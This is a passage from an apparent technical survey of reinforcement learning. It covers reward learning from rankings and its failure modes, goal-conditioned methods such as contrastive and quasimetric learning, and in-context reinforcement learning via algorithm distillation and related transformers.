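Suppose a robot has to push a cup to a mark 10 cm away, on a table whose edge is 20 cm away. In three demonstrations, the cup moves 2, 4 and 6 cm, and a person ranks them in that order from worst to best. For simplicity, assume each run's return depends only on where the cup stops.

| Cup stops at | Reward A: distance pushed | Reward B: minus the distance from the mark |
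|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 2 | −8 |
| 4 cm | 4 | −6 |
| 6 cm | 6 | −4 |
| 10 cm | 10 | 0 |
| 20 cm | 20 | −10 |

Reward B is the true one. A is exactly 10 higher than B in all three demonstrations, so both rewards give the same difference for every pair and the same loss, 0.27. Repeating these demonstrations would not show which reward is correct. A policy that optimises B stops at the mark, while one that optimises A pushes the cup to the edge, a worse result than any demonstration. One run that overshot to 15 cm, ranked below the 6 cm run, would have ruled out A.

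A ranking can also leave it unclear which step made a run better. The three records from earlier earned 5, 10 and 8. One reward function gives 1 to a2, 2 to b2 and nothing to the other steps. Another gives 1 to a2, 0.5 to b2 and 1.5 to the step from T. Both predict returns of 0, 2 and 1 for the three records, so they fit the ranking equally well. From S, the first favours a1 followed by b2, which has a true return of 15, while the second favours a2, which has a true return of 8.

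### Optimising a mistaken reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for this problem under favourable conditions. They added noise to an expert policy to produce runs of varying quality, used the true reward to compare 52,326 pairs of runs, and gave the reward network all the information it needed to recover that reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

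| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but the policies trained on them did badly. The bad policy scored higher than the good one under each learned reward, so poor optimisation was not the cause. In the feeding task, the bad policy had a learned return of 277 and the good policy had 124.

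The feeding robot's mistake resembled pushing the cup past the mark. In almost every run, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative behind the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and sometimes past it. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun rapidly, partly because the network had learned to reward joint speed. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved the policy.

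Optimisation makes such errors worse because it favours states where the learned reward is too high, much as taking a maximum over actions selects overestimated values. The policy then moves away from the states on which the comparisons tested the reward. Testing the reward on more runs from the original source cannot detect this, and Tien and colleagues found that even rewards with over 99% accuracy sometimes produced poor policies.

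### Reward learning in 2025 and 2026

One way to limit the damage is to keep the policy near the data. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward with T-REX, uses it to label a fixed dataset, and trains a policy with TD3+BC, whose cloning penalty discourages unfamiliar actions. The headline results use the best of four ranking sizes for each dataset. When the same size is used for every dataset, the average score over twelve D4RL datasets is between 80 and 82, whichever size is chosen, compared with 83 for the true reward, 49 for plain cloning and 36 for a constant reward. On these tasks, learning from a ranking therefore works almost as well as using the true reward. However, the rankings came from the true returns, and human rankings would probably contain more errors.

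Long tasks with setbacks require changes to the ranking method. When D-REX compares pieces of two runs, the piece from the better run starts at the same point as the other piece or later, which favours rewards that rise over time. But in a game of capture-the-flag between teams of boats, a team can lose ground. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) compare whole games instead, discard pairs whose ranking contradicts the score, and require the reward to rise from start to end in a win and fall in a loss. Their learned reward followed captures by both sides, while D-REX's was too noisy to show them clearly. They did not train a policy on either reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well their reward withstands optimisation.

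Correct rankings can still produce the wrong reward if some comparisons are missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with three actions, of which the first is best and the third is worthless. Two demonstrators who nearly always take the second action and one who takes the first all rank above a demonstrator who takes the third. No ranking compares the first action with the second. If the total reward is fixed, minimising the T-REX loss assigns all of it to the second action, because that action appears in more of the higher-ranked runs.

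Their own method replaces the ranking with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. It was tested in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that assumes people take better actions more often, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Combining limits suits demonstrators with different partial skills, but someone has to supply or tune the limits.

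*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) updates the reward as the policy changes. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal and suboptimal policies in different proportions. The method learns to predict who produced each recorded action, and from this it estimates the demonstrators' skill and the probability that each action came from the optimal policy. It needs at least one answer from an expert to identify which of the two policies is optimal. It uses a score based on the estimated probabilities as the reward, and keeps retraining the scoring model on the new policy's behaviour.

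In simulated control tasks where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal, the method performed about as well as methods trained on the optimal part alone. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that maximises the score may not match the optimal policy, because it can concentrate on a few highly scored situations. They also assume that the optimal behaviour is already in the data, so the method's success is evidence that a learner can find good behaviour among bad, but not that it can infer a goal no demonstrator achieved.

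## The view that structure and scale let short-range learning reach distant goals

If the goal is only to reach a given state, a learner doesn't need to infer a hidden goal from poor demonstrations. A robot that wanders into the kitchen has shown one way to get there, whatever it was trying to do. Goal-conditioned learning trains a single policy π(a | s, g), where g is the requested state.

The data usually contain many short trips but rarely the long one that a user requests. Some researchers argue that a learner can master short trips and then handle long ones with little or no further training. This requires the estimates for short and long trips to agree. The designer can build that agreement into the network's structure, or a very large network may learn it.

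### Learning which states follow which

Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates values by learning to distinguish real futures from random ones. In the version by Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the program picks a recorded state and action, then looks up a state that came later in the same run, choosing nearer states more often. This is a positive example, g⁺. A future state taken from a random point in the data is a negative example, g⁻. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the candidate future, and the inner product of the two lists is a score f. Training maximises

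E[ log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))) ]

where σ converts a score into a probability. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score becomes

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

The term p(g | s, a) is the probability of sampling g as a future state after action a in state s, and p(g) is the probability of sampling g as a future state across all states and actions. Suppose the kitchen makes up 1% of all sampled futures, 6% of those after turning right and 2% of those after turning left. The scores, log(p(g | s, a) / p(g)), are then log 6 = 1.79 for right and log 2 = 0.69 for left, so the policy turns right. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s, a) is the action's value when the reward is for reaching g and staying there.

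This is Monte Carlo learning. The training examples are observed outcomes, so errors do not build up through a chain of backups. But the outcomes reflect what the people in the data did, and Eysenbach and colleagues say the method estimates values only for the policy that collected the data. Suppose nine walkers in ten turn left at a junction and need 20 steps to reach the kitchen, while the tenth turns right and needs 4, so the average trip from the junction takes 18.4 steps. A policy that picks the action with the highest score will turn right if it gets to the junction, but from further back it may prefer another route that takes 10 steps. In the original method, the agent then acts on its improved policy and learns from the new outcomes.

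### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

The value of reaching a goal can also take the form of a distance, such as the number of steps that the best policy needs. Such distances obey the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for any waypoint w, because going through w is one way to reach g. The distance can differ between the two directions, as when climbing a hill takes longer than coming down. A distance with these properties is a quasimetric. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the lowest achievable costs of reaching goals always form a quasimetric, whereas the costs under a worse policy may not.

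Suppose one group of walkers takes a detour from a hostel to a lake and needs 20 steps. A second group walks from the hostel to a bridge in 3 steps, and a third walks from the bridge to the lake in 4. A Monte Carlo estimate puts the lake 20 steps from the hostel, but the triangle inequality allows at most 3 + 4 = 7. Path relaxation replaces the long distance with the shortest total through any waypoint, which lowers it to 7 even though no group walked the whole route.

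The inequality does not determine which estimate has to change. A network that obeys it while fitting all three figures by least squares would give 15.7, 7.3 and 8.3, overestimating the two short trips. If the walkers who took 3 steps to the bridge dawdled, the inequality cannot shorten that estimate unless the learner breaks their trip into smaller pieces. If everyone had followed the same memoryless policy, the average times would already obey the inequality, so it would not shorten any estimate.

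Quasimetric networks obey the inequality whatever their weights. In a simple design, an encoder gives each state a list of numbers, and the distance from x to y is

d(x, y) = max(0, x₁ − y₁, x₂ − y₂, …)

If a valley is represented by the numbers (5, 0) and a hilltop by (0, 1), the distance going up is 5 and the distance coming down is 1. The triangle inequality holds because, in each position, the difference between x and z equals the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z.

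The method of Wang, Torralba and colleagues, quasimetric reinforcement learning or QRL, applies the inequality to single steps. It chooses the network's weights to

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ the cost of the step, for every recorded step from s to s′.

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can get. The inequality keeps the estimate from exceeding the length of any recorded path, and the maximisation keeps it from being too short. They prove that the result is the true shortest distance if the environment is deterministic and the data has sufficient coverage. QRL takes no maximum over actions, but it still puts optimality in the objective, because the shortest available route determines the estimated distance.

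One experiment compared QRL with other methods on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill, using data from random driving. Only QRL accurately recovered the structure of the true optimal distances. Contrastive learning estimated the random driver's distances inaccurately, and even an accurate estimate would not have given the optimal distances.

A quasimetric network still has to learn which moves are possible. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, point out that the quasimetric structure links distances across states but does not show which paths are blocked, and that QRL's constraints cover only the sampled steps. One of their examples is a vehicle that can turn and drive but cannot slide sideways. It can still move slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. Their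 method estimates which changes of position such combinations allow and limits how fast the learned distance can vary in those directions. They report that it mostly outperforms QRL.

### From 25 steps to 400

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the argument for long trips its clearest form. They call a policy planning invariant if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way:

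π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

PLAN is a procedure that picks the waypoint. A policy has horizon generalisation if being optimal for all pairs of states closer together than some distance makes it optimal for all pairs. Planning invariance provably leads to horizon generalisation when the waypoints lie on shortest routes.

Suppose a policy is optimal for goals up to 25 steps away and is given a goal 50 steps away. A shortest route to that goal has a waypoint 25 steps from the start. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action for the goal as it would for the waypoint, and that action is optimal for reaching the waypoint because the waypoint is within 25 steps. Since the waypoint is on a shortest route, the action is also an optimal first step towards the goal. The same reasoning applies at each later step until the goal is within 25 steps, so the policy is optimal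 for goals up to 50 steps away. Repeating the argument extends the range to 100 steps, then 200, then 400.

The proof requires the policy to be competent on short trips from every state. A random policy is perfectly planning invariant, because it ignores the goal, but it cannot reliably reach even nearby goals. A single 25-step stretch that the data never covered could make a 400-step route fail. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach state the assumption of short-range competence and do not claim generalisation to unseen states.

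Real policies also lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. If each doubling multiplies the success rate by η, a policy that always succeeds at 25 steps succeeds at 400 steps with probability η⁴, which is 41% for η = 0.8 and 6% for η = 0.5. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach define a policy's reach as its success rate added up over all distances, and show that reach is infinite once η is at least 0.5. A policy with infinite reach can still fail on 94% of goals at 16 times its starting range.

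The distance must also be accurate over long ranges. A distance that is exact up to 40 steps and equals 40 for everything further away obeys the triangle inequality and is correct for every short trip. But for a goal 100 steps away, every action looks equally good until one of them brings the goal within 40 steps. The doubling argument fails because there is no halfway waypoint under this distance. Accurate short distances and the triangle inequality are therefore not enough, which is why QRL also pushes states apart.

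The theorem avoids this problem by using the successor distance, which *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) introduced:

d(s, g) = min over π of log [ p^π(g | g) / p^π(g | s) ]

Here p^π(g | s) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π visits g after starting from s. In a deterministic environment, this distance is the number of steps on the shortest route multiplied by log(1/γ). The theorem's policy chooses the action that minimises a version of this distance that also depends on the action. But the distance already contains a minimum over all policies, so a policy that follows it exactly is optimal at any range without the doubling argument. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach acknowledge that from one perspective the property is "trivial", and that Q-learning already has it. The theorem shows that optimal behaviour is consistent across distances, but it does not show that a network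 trained only on short trips will learn the right long distances.

One experiment on a small navigation task measured average travel times in a set of short runs, then applied path relaxation until the estimates stopped changing. The resulting policy generalised almost perfectly to longer trips, but this procedure closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to compute shortest paths. With neural networks, CMD-1, which combines contrastive learning with a quasimetric network, had an η of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for contrastive learning with a symmetric distance. In another experiment, policies for a simulated four-legged robot were trained on goals up to 10 metres away and tested on more distant ones. Both the training algorithm and the network's structure affected how much success declined with distance, but no method generalised perfectly.

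### Temporal Metric Distillation

Contrastive learning estimates distances under the recorded behaviour, and QRL finds shortest paths only in deterministic environments. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng et al., 2025) combines the two approaches in Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which starts with contrastive estimates of the distances in the data and imposes three conditions on them. These distances are defined for both states and state-action pairs, where (s, a) means being in state s and having just chosen action a.

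The triangle inequality applies to all of these points, and the quasimetric network guarantees it. Action invariance requires

d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every action a

because an agent in s can choose any action at no cost. Consistency over transitions requires

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[ exp(−d(s′, g)) ]

where the average is over the states s′ that may follow. The distance after choosing an action therefore depends on all of its possible results.

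Together, the conditions have the same effect as the maximum in the Bellman equation. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) is at most d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g), and action invariance makes the first term zero. So d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g) for every action, which means d(s, g) is at most the distance after the best action. At the junction, the kitchen is 20 steps away after choosing left and 4 after choosing right. The junction is therefore at most 4 steps from the kitchen, even though the average recorded trip took 18.4. Consistency then gives a distance of 5 for an action that leads to the junction in one step, and shortens the distances from states further back in the same way.

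Myers, Zheng and colleagues prove that TMD converges to the distances of the best policy. The estimates start at or above those distances, and applying TMD's conditions lowers them until they match. The proof requires data that covers every state and every action, which is more than tabular Q-learning requires when it is restricted to recorded actions.

With incomplete data, TMD may have the same weakness as an unrestrained maximum. Its action-invariance loss pairs each state with actions recorded in other states. If the network underestimates the distance to the goal after an action that was never tried in the current state, the triangle inequality makes the current state look too close to the goal. As a precaution, the policy's training objective adds a cloning penalty to the learned distance, much as TD3+BC does with action values. TMD still uses temporal-difference learning, because it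 trains distances towards estimates at the next state, but it has no explicit maximum.

The table shows success rates on some of the OGBench datasets that Myers, Zheng and colleagues used. On datasets marked "short runs", the learner must join parts of several trajectories. GCIVL is the goal-conditioned form of IVL, which is related to implicit Q-learning.

| Task | TMD | Contrastive | QRL | GCIVL | Goal-conditioned cloning |
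|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, short runs | 68.5% | 36.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 29.0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, short runs | 37.3% | 10.8% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short runs | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, long runs | 81.5% | 82.7% | 74.6% | 15.7% | 24.0% |
| Moving point, maze with random teleporters, short runs | 29.3% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 44.4% | 31.5% |
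| Robot arm and household objects, noisy data | 19.6% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 26.4% | 1.2% |

TMD scored highest on 10 of the 16 datasets in the full comparison. Its advantage over contrastive learning was large where the runs were short and disappeared in the large maze with long runs. GCIVL, which uses backups, did better in the teleporter maze and on the noisy object task. No method did well in the giant maze with short runs.

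Myers, Zheng and colleagues removed parts of TMD one at a time in the teleporter maze. Success fell from 29.3% to 18.5% without consistency over transitions, to 13.3% without action invariance and to 9.8% without the contrastive loss. TMD therefore relies heavily on good estimates of what happened in the data, and its conditions cannot replace them. But the task was a poor choice for showing the method's value, since simple goal-conditioned cloning did as well there as the complete method.

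Later work has extended the approach to longer tasks. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) fit a quasimetric to the results of many steps at once. They report that this outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and let a real robot arm join skills from different recordings. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that the method typically makes stronger assumptions about the task than ordinary temporal-difference learning, and can perform worse when the task doesn't fit the quasimetric structure. *NFTR* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to measure how much of a detour a waypoint would be, which doesn't require exact distances.

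### Better representations for cloning

A goal-conditioned clone trains only on goals from later in the same run, so it may fail when the current state and the goal come from different runs. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) try to make such pairs resemble those seen in training by changing how the network represents states.

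Suppose one run goes from A to W and another from W to F. The clone has been trained to go from A to W but has never been given F as a goal when starting from A. If the network represents F much as it represents W, then giving it F as the goal will produce the actions that lead to W. From there, the clone can reach F using what it learned from the second run.

Their method, BYOL-γ, encourages this similarity by adding a prediction task to ordinary cloning. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of numbers, and a predictor ψ tries to guess the encoding of a state k steps later in the run:

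ψ(φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≈ φ(sₜ₊ₖ)

The gap k is random, and longer gaps are less common. A second predictor works backwards from the later state. If only these two prediction tasks trained the encoder, it could make prediction easy by giving every state the same encoding. The cloning objective prevents this because the policy needs to distinguish states to choose actions.

Contrastive learning can also shape a clone's representations, but it tends to encode states from different runs too far apart. Two such states can only appear together as a negative example, which pushes their encodings apart even if one is easy to reach from the other. BYOL-γ avoids this push because it uses no negative examples.

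On eight OGBench datasets, BYOL-γ averaged 35% success, compared with 26% for plain goal-conditioned cloning and 27% for cloning with contrastive representations. The gains were largest in mazes without camera images. For example, success rose from 29% to 51% for a humanoid in a medium maze, and from 3% to 19% for a four-legged robot in a large one. With images, the average rose only from 34% to 37%. These figures may be slightly high, because Lawson and colleagues tried four weights for the prediction task and reported the best for each environment. They did the same for the other representation methods.

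Predicting only the next state, rather than distant states, lowered the average success rate over seven datasets from 33% to 24%. The training runs in the mazes covered at most four cells, and success rates fell as goals moved beyond that range. BYOL-γ's success rate fell more slowly than those of the other methods, but no method reached the furthest goals in the giant maze.

BYOL-γ never compares actions by value, in training or when it acts, so its improvement over plain cloning comes entirely from generalisation. It can combine recorded trajectories, but its training doesn't favour short ones over long ones. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) add that preference by describing each goal with its shortest distances from all other states. This representation also improves goal-conditioned policies, but Park et al. learn the distances with implicit Q-learning, so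 it depends on an explicit optimality term.

### Networks up to 1,000 layers deep

The case for scale is that a large enough network can learn the layout of a task without built-in geometry. Reinforcement learning typically uses networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. The agents collected their own experience in simulation, without demonstrations. The table shows how many of 1,000 time steps they spent near the goal.

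| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, maze that starts by leading away from the goal | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in the U-shaped maze. Temporal-difference methods did not improve beyond four layers, and this difference matters for later tests of how large value networks should be.

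Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues also tested whether deeper networks cope better with unfamiliar distances. They trained a four-legged robot only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then gave it more distant goals around a U-shaped wall. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away. The 64-layer network did much better and sometimes reached the hardest. In a related maze, the 4-layer network's values seemed to follow the straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the route around it.

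A policy can also benefit from this knowledge of the layout without a deeper network. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) replace the goal's coordinates in the policy's input with the direction and distance to the goal in the contrastive network's own representation. Their agents, which also practised on waypoints, achieved higher final success than standard contrastive agents on seven of nine tasks. On the easiest pushing task, success rose from 4.4% to 55.4%, while a standard policy widened to the same size reached 4.7%. On a task where a robot moves a ball, success fell from 22.6% to 12.9%, which the researchers attribute to the waypoints.

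Depth did not make up for missing data. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on a third agent's experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third agent had a deep network and explored well, but both learners did badly when it had a shallow network and explored poorly. Much of the benefit of depth in the main experiments therefore came from agents finding better data themselves.

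The results on fixed datasets were much weaker. When Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues deepened contrastive networks from 4 to 64 layers on three OGBench datasets, performance fell sharply on two and rose slightly on the third. The added depth helped goal-conditioned cloning on the one dataset they report, but not plain cloning or QRL. Adding a quasimetric network to a deep contrastive agent gave mixed results even when the agent could explore.

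## The view that a model can imitate improvement itself

When a program learns by practice, its log records clumsy early attempts followed by skilled later ones. A model trained simply to copy the logged actions imitates a mixture of the two. Some researchers instead keep the attempts in order and train a model to predict each action from everything that happened before it. To predict well, the model has to learn how the program improved, and it may then improve at a new task in the same way.

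Suppose a program makes six attempts at a task, called episodes, and earns rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A memoryless model trained to imitate this log earns 5 on average in every episode. A model that copies the whole history exactly also averages 5, but it improves from 0 to 10, and its user can keep the skill it ends with. The last episode alone would show good behaviour on that task, but not how to find good behaviour on another.

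### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything that happened while it learned. They then trained a transformer to minimise

L = − Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards, which spans several episodes. This is the cloning objective with a longer input. Training never compares actions by value, and the user doesn't request a return, as in outcome conditioning. On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty history and adds its own attempts to it, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, because all the learning on the new task happens in the model's input, or context.

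In one test, Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps per episode on a 9 × 9 grid and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a hidden goal square. It sees its own position but not the goal, so it has to search and then remember where the reward appeared. Dark Key-to-Door adds an invisible key that the agent must find before a door will open. There are 6,561 possible versions of this task. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of them, yet the model became nearly optimal on tasks that were mostly new. In Watermaze, where the agent uses camera images to look for a hidden platform, the model came within 13% of a method that could practise during training.

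The same transformer trained only on expert runs failed to explore or improve in most tests. Laskin and colleagues also started both models in Dark Room with part of another learner's history. The expert-trained model improved slightly and then stayed near that learner's level, while the model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. The model trained on histories needed a context of two to four episodes, since a much shorter one contains little evidence of progress.

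The distilled transformer learned a new task in fewer steps than the source algorithm, though the source reached slightly higher final scores. In the grid tasks, the source ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience, but each saved history followed only one copy. That copy improved faster than it could have from its own experience alone, and the transformer learned to improve at the same pace. Keeping only every tenth episode of a history has a similar effect, because each recorded episode is then a bigger improvement on the one before.

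### The source algorithm as a ceiling

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly fitted model learns:

π(a | h) = Σ P(M | h) · P(a | h, M), summed over the possible tasks M

Here P(M | h) is the probability of task M given the history, and P(a | h, M) is the probability that the source algorithm would take action a at that point in task M. The model infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would.

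An ordinary learner chooses actions using only its own history, so P(a | h, M) is the same for every task M that fits the history, and the formula reduces to the source algorithm. Inferring the task matters when the recorded actions depend on information missing from the model's input, such as the experience of the other 99 copies.

For example, suppose a goal lies to the left or the right, and the history makes left 80% likely. The source, which has more information, heads for the true goal 90% of the time. The model then goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Once the history identifies the goal, the model heads for it 90% of the time, like the source. An exact copy can therefore learn from less experience than its source, but it cannot end up better on the tasks it trained on.

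The model may also copy the source algorithm's faults. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) applied the method to four simulated robot tasks. Beaussant and Mounsif used different source algorithms for different tasks, partly because some fast-learning algorithms have sudden drops in performance that the model might imitate. They also replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network that processes long histories more efficiently, and it outperformed a transformer of similar size on all four tasks.

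### Optimal labels instead of histories

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed this ceiling by changing what the model predicts. Their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) receives a state and a set of past interactions with a task, and learns to predict the optimal action in that state. The interactions can be random.

In the example with the hidden goal, DPT goes left 80% of the time when the goal is 80% likely to be on the left, and always heads for the goal once the history shows where it is. This is posterior sampling, which picks a task at random according to how well each one fits the evidence, then acts optimally for that task. The model explores without being trained to explore, because its actions vary while the goal is uncertain.

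*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) distinguishes the algorithm that gathers the context from the expert that the model imitates. In algorithm distillation they are the same, so the model inherits the weaknesses of the algorithm that gathered its data. DPT imitates an optimal expert and can outperform the behaviour in its context. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the model chose repeatedly among options whose average rewards shared a hidden structure, so trying one gave information about others. The data-gathering algorithm did not use this structure, but DPT learned to use it and matched an algorithm designed for such problems.

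However, DPT's labels are already optimal, so the model doesn't improve on them. Someone has to know the best action in every training task or find it by running another learning algorithm. As with the advantage labels used to train robots, the optimality comes from the data rather than the objective.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao's experiments show how much the labels can matter. Their recurrent version of algorithm distillation keeps recent steps in full and compresses older ones into a small set of learned vectors. It scored higher than ordinary distillation in both Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door. It also beat DPT in Dark Room but scored below it in Dark Key-to-Door, a result Ma and colleagues attribute to a source algorithm that was far from optimal.

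The main benefit of the recurrent version is its lower cost. The table gives the computation per action, in millions of operations.

| Task | Ordinary distillation | Recurrent version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices with an interruption | 263.4 | 43.0 | 0.16 |
| Dark Room | 144.8 | 27.8 | 0.19 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 203.4 | 85.9 | 0.42 |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 1,840 | 130.6 | 0.07 |

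On the robot-arm tasks, the recurrent version generally matched or beat ordinary distillation. In the interrupted task, 50 useless steps separated two sets of 50 choices. A model with a short context lost the information about which options were good and had to explore again, but the recurrent model retained it. The recurrent model also handled interruptions of 100 and 200 steps after training only on interruptions of 50, while ordinary distillation with a long context became much worse. Better memory helps a model follow its source more closely, but it does not raise the limit on how well the model can perform.

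### Artificial histories made from noise

Algorithm distillation needs thousands of learning histories, which take a lot of computation to produce. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) make artificial histories from a demonstrator that does not learn. Each history begins with completely random actions, and the share of random actions gradually falls. D-REX uses noise in a similar way to rank runs, but noise distillation never learns a reward function.

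To test training on suboptimal data, Zisman and colleagues ended the noise reduction early, so the best behaviour in the data earned only 40% of the optimal return in Dark Room and 50% in the other two tasks. The trained model did much better than that on goals it had never seen.

| Task | Best behaviour in the data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
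| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

An exact copy would have reproduced the remaining noise, so the model must have generalised. It may have averaged the noise out. Dark Room has five actions, so a demonstrator that acts randomly half the time still takes the intended action 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that favours the most likely action would remove most of the errors. The model may also have extrapolated, because the noise falls in every history and the model could continue that trend past the end of the data. These results don't show how much each effect contributed.

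Both explanations require the demonstrator's faults to be random. Like D-REX, the method would treat a consistent fault as part of the improvement. The demonstrators in the two grid tasks had no consistent faults because they were programs that had the goal's location and went straight to it.

The method also needs enough examples of every part of the task. When the Key-to-Door demonstrator was limited to 30% of the optimal return, the model still outperformed the data but struggled to find the door. At 15% it failed to learn effectively, probably because the data contained too few visits to the door. The pace of improvement also mattered, with the best results when the noise fell over 2,000 episodes per goal. Zisman and colleagues suggest that a faster fall leaves too little exploration in the data, while a slower one makes the improvement hard to detect within a limited context.

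A simpler idea is to sort existing runs from worst to best and treat them as a learning history. Zisman and colleagues report a flaw in how an earlier method that did this was evaluated, so it is still unclear whether sorting works.

### Weighting the better actions

Many organisations have large logs of mediocre behaviour but no learning histories or optimal labels. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) train an in-context model on such logs. They extend advantage-weighted regression to many tasks, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated advantages.

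The advantages are hard to estimate because the log doesn't label trajectories by task, and there may be only a few from each task. The method, called the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), therefore trains two more transformers to estimate values from the earlier part of each trajectory. They learn from observed returns, with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation. DIT thus contains an explicit optimality term, and its improvement does not come from imitation alone.

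Dong and colleagues mixed optimal and random actions in a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room so that the data averaged less than 30% of the optimal reward. They trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. Over 40 episodes, DIT started below DPT and algorithm distillation but soon overtook both. The same model without the weighting performed poorly, so DIT's success was due to the weighting.

DIT also beat algorithm distillation and the unweighted model on two simulated robot tasks, reaching a position with an arm and running at a target speed. DPT, which had optimal labels, led DIT by more on the arm task than on the running task. Dong and colleagues say that the recorded behaviour must earn reasonable rewards, and that a learner is very unlikely to infer near-optimal actions from random trajectories alone. Their Dark Room data met this condition by design, because part of it came from an optimal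 policy.

### Learning to search in writing

A language model can also imitate the search for a solution, including the dead ends. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, a player can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98.

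Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple strategies to write out 500,000 searches, including the wrong turns and backtracking. Only 57% of the searches found a solution. A 250-million-parameter model trained on these searches solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers. The same kind of model trained on 500,000 correct solutions, without the search, solved 25.73%.

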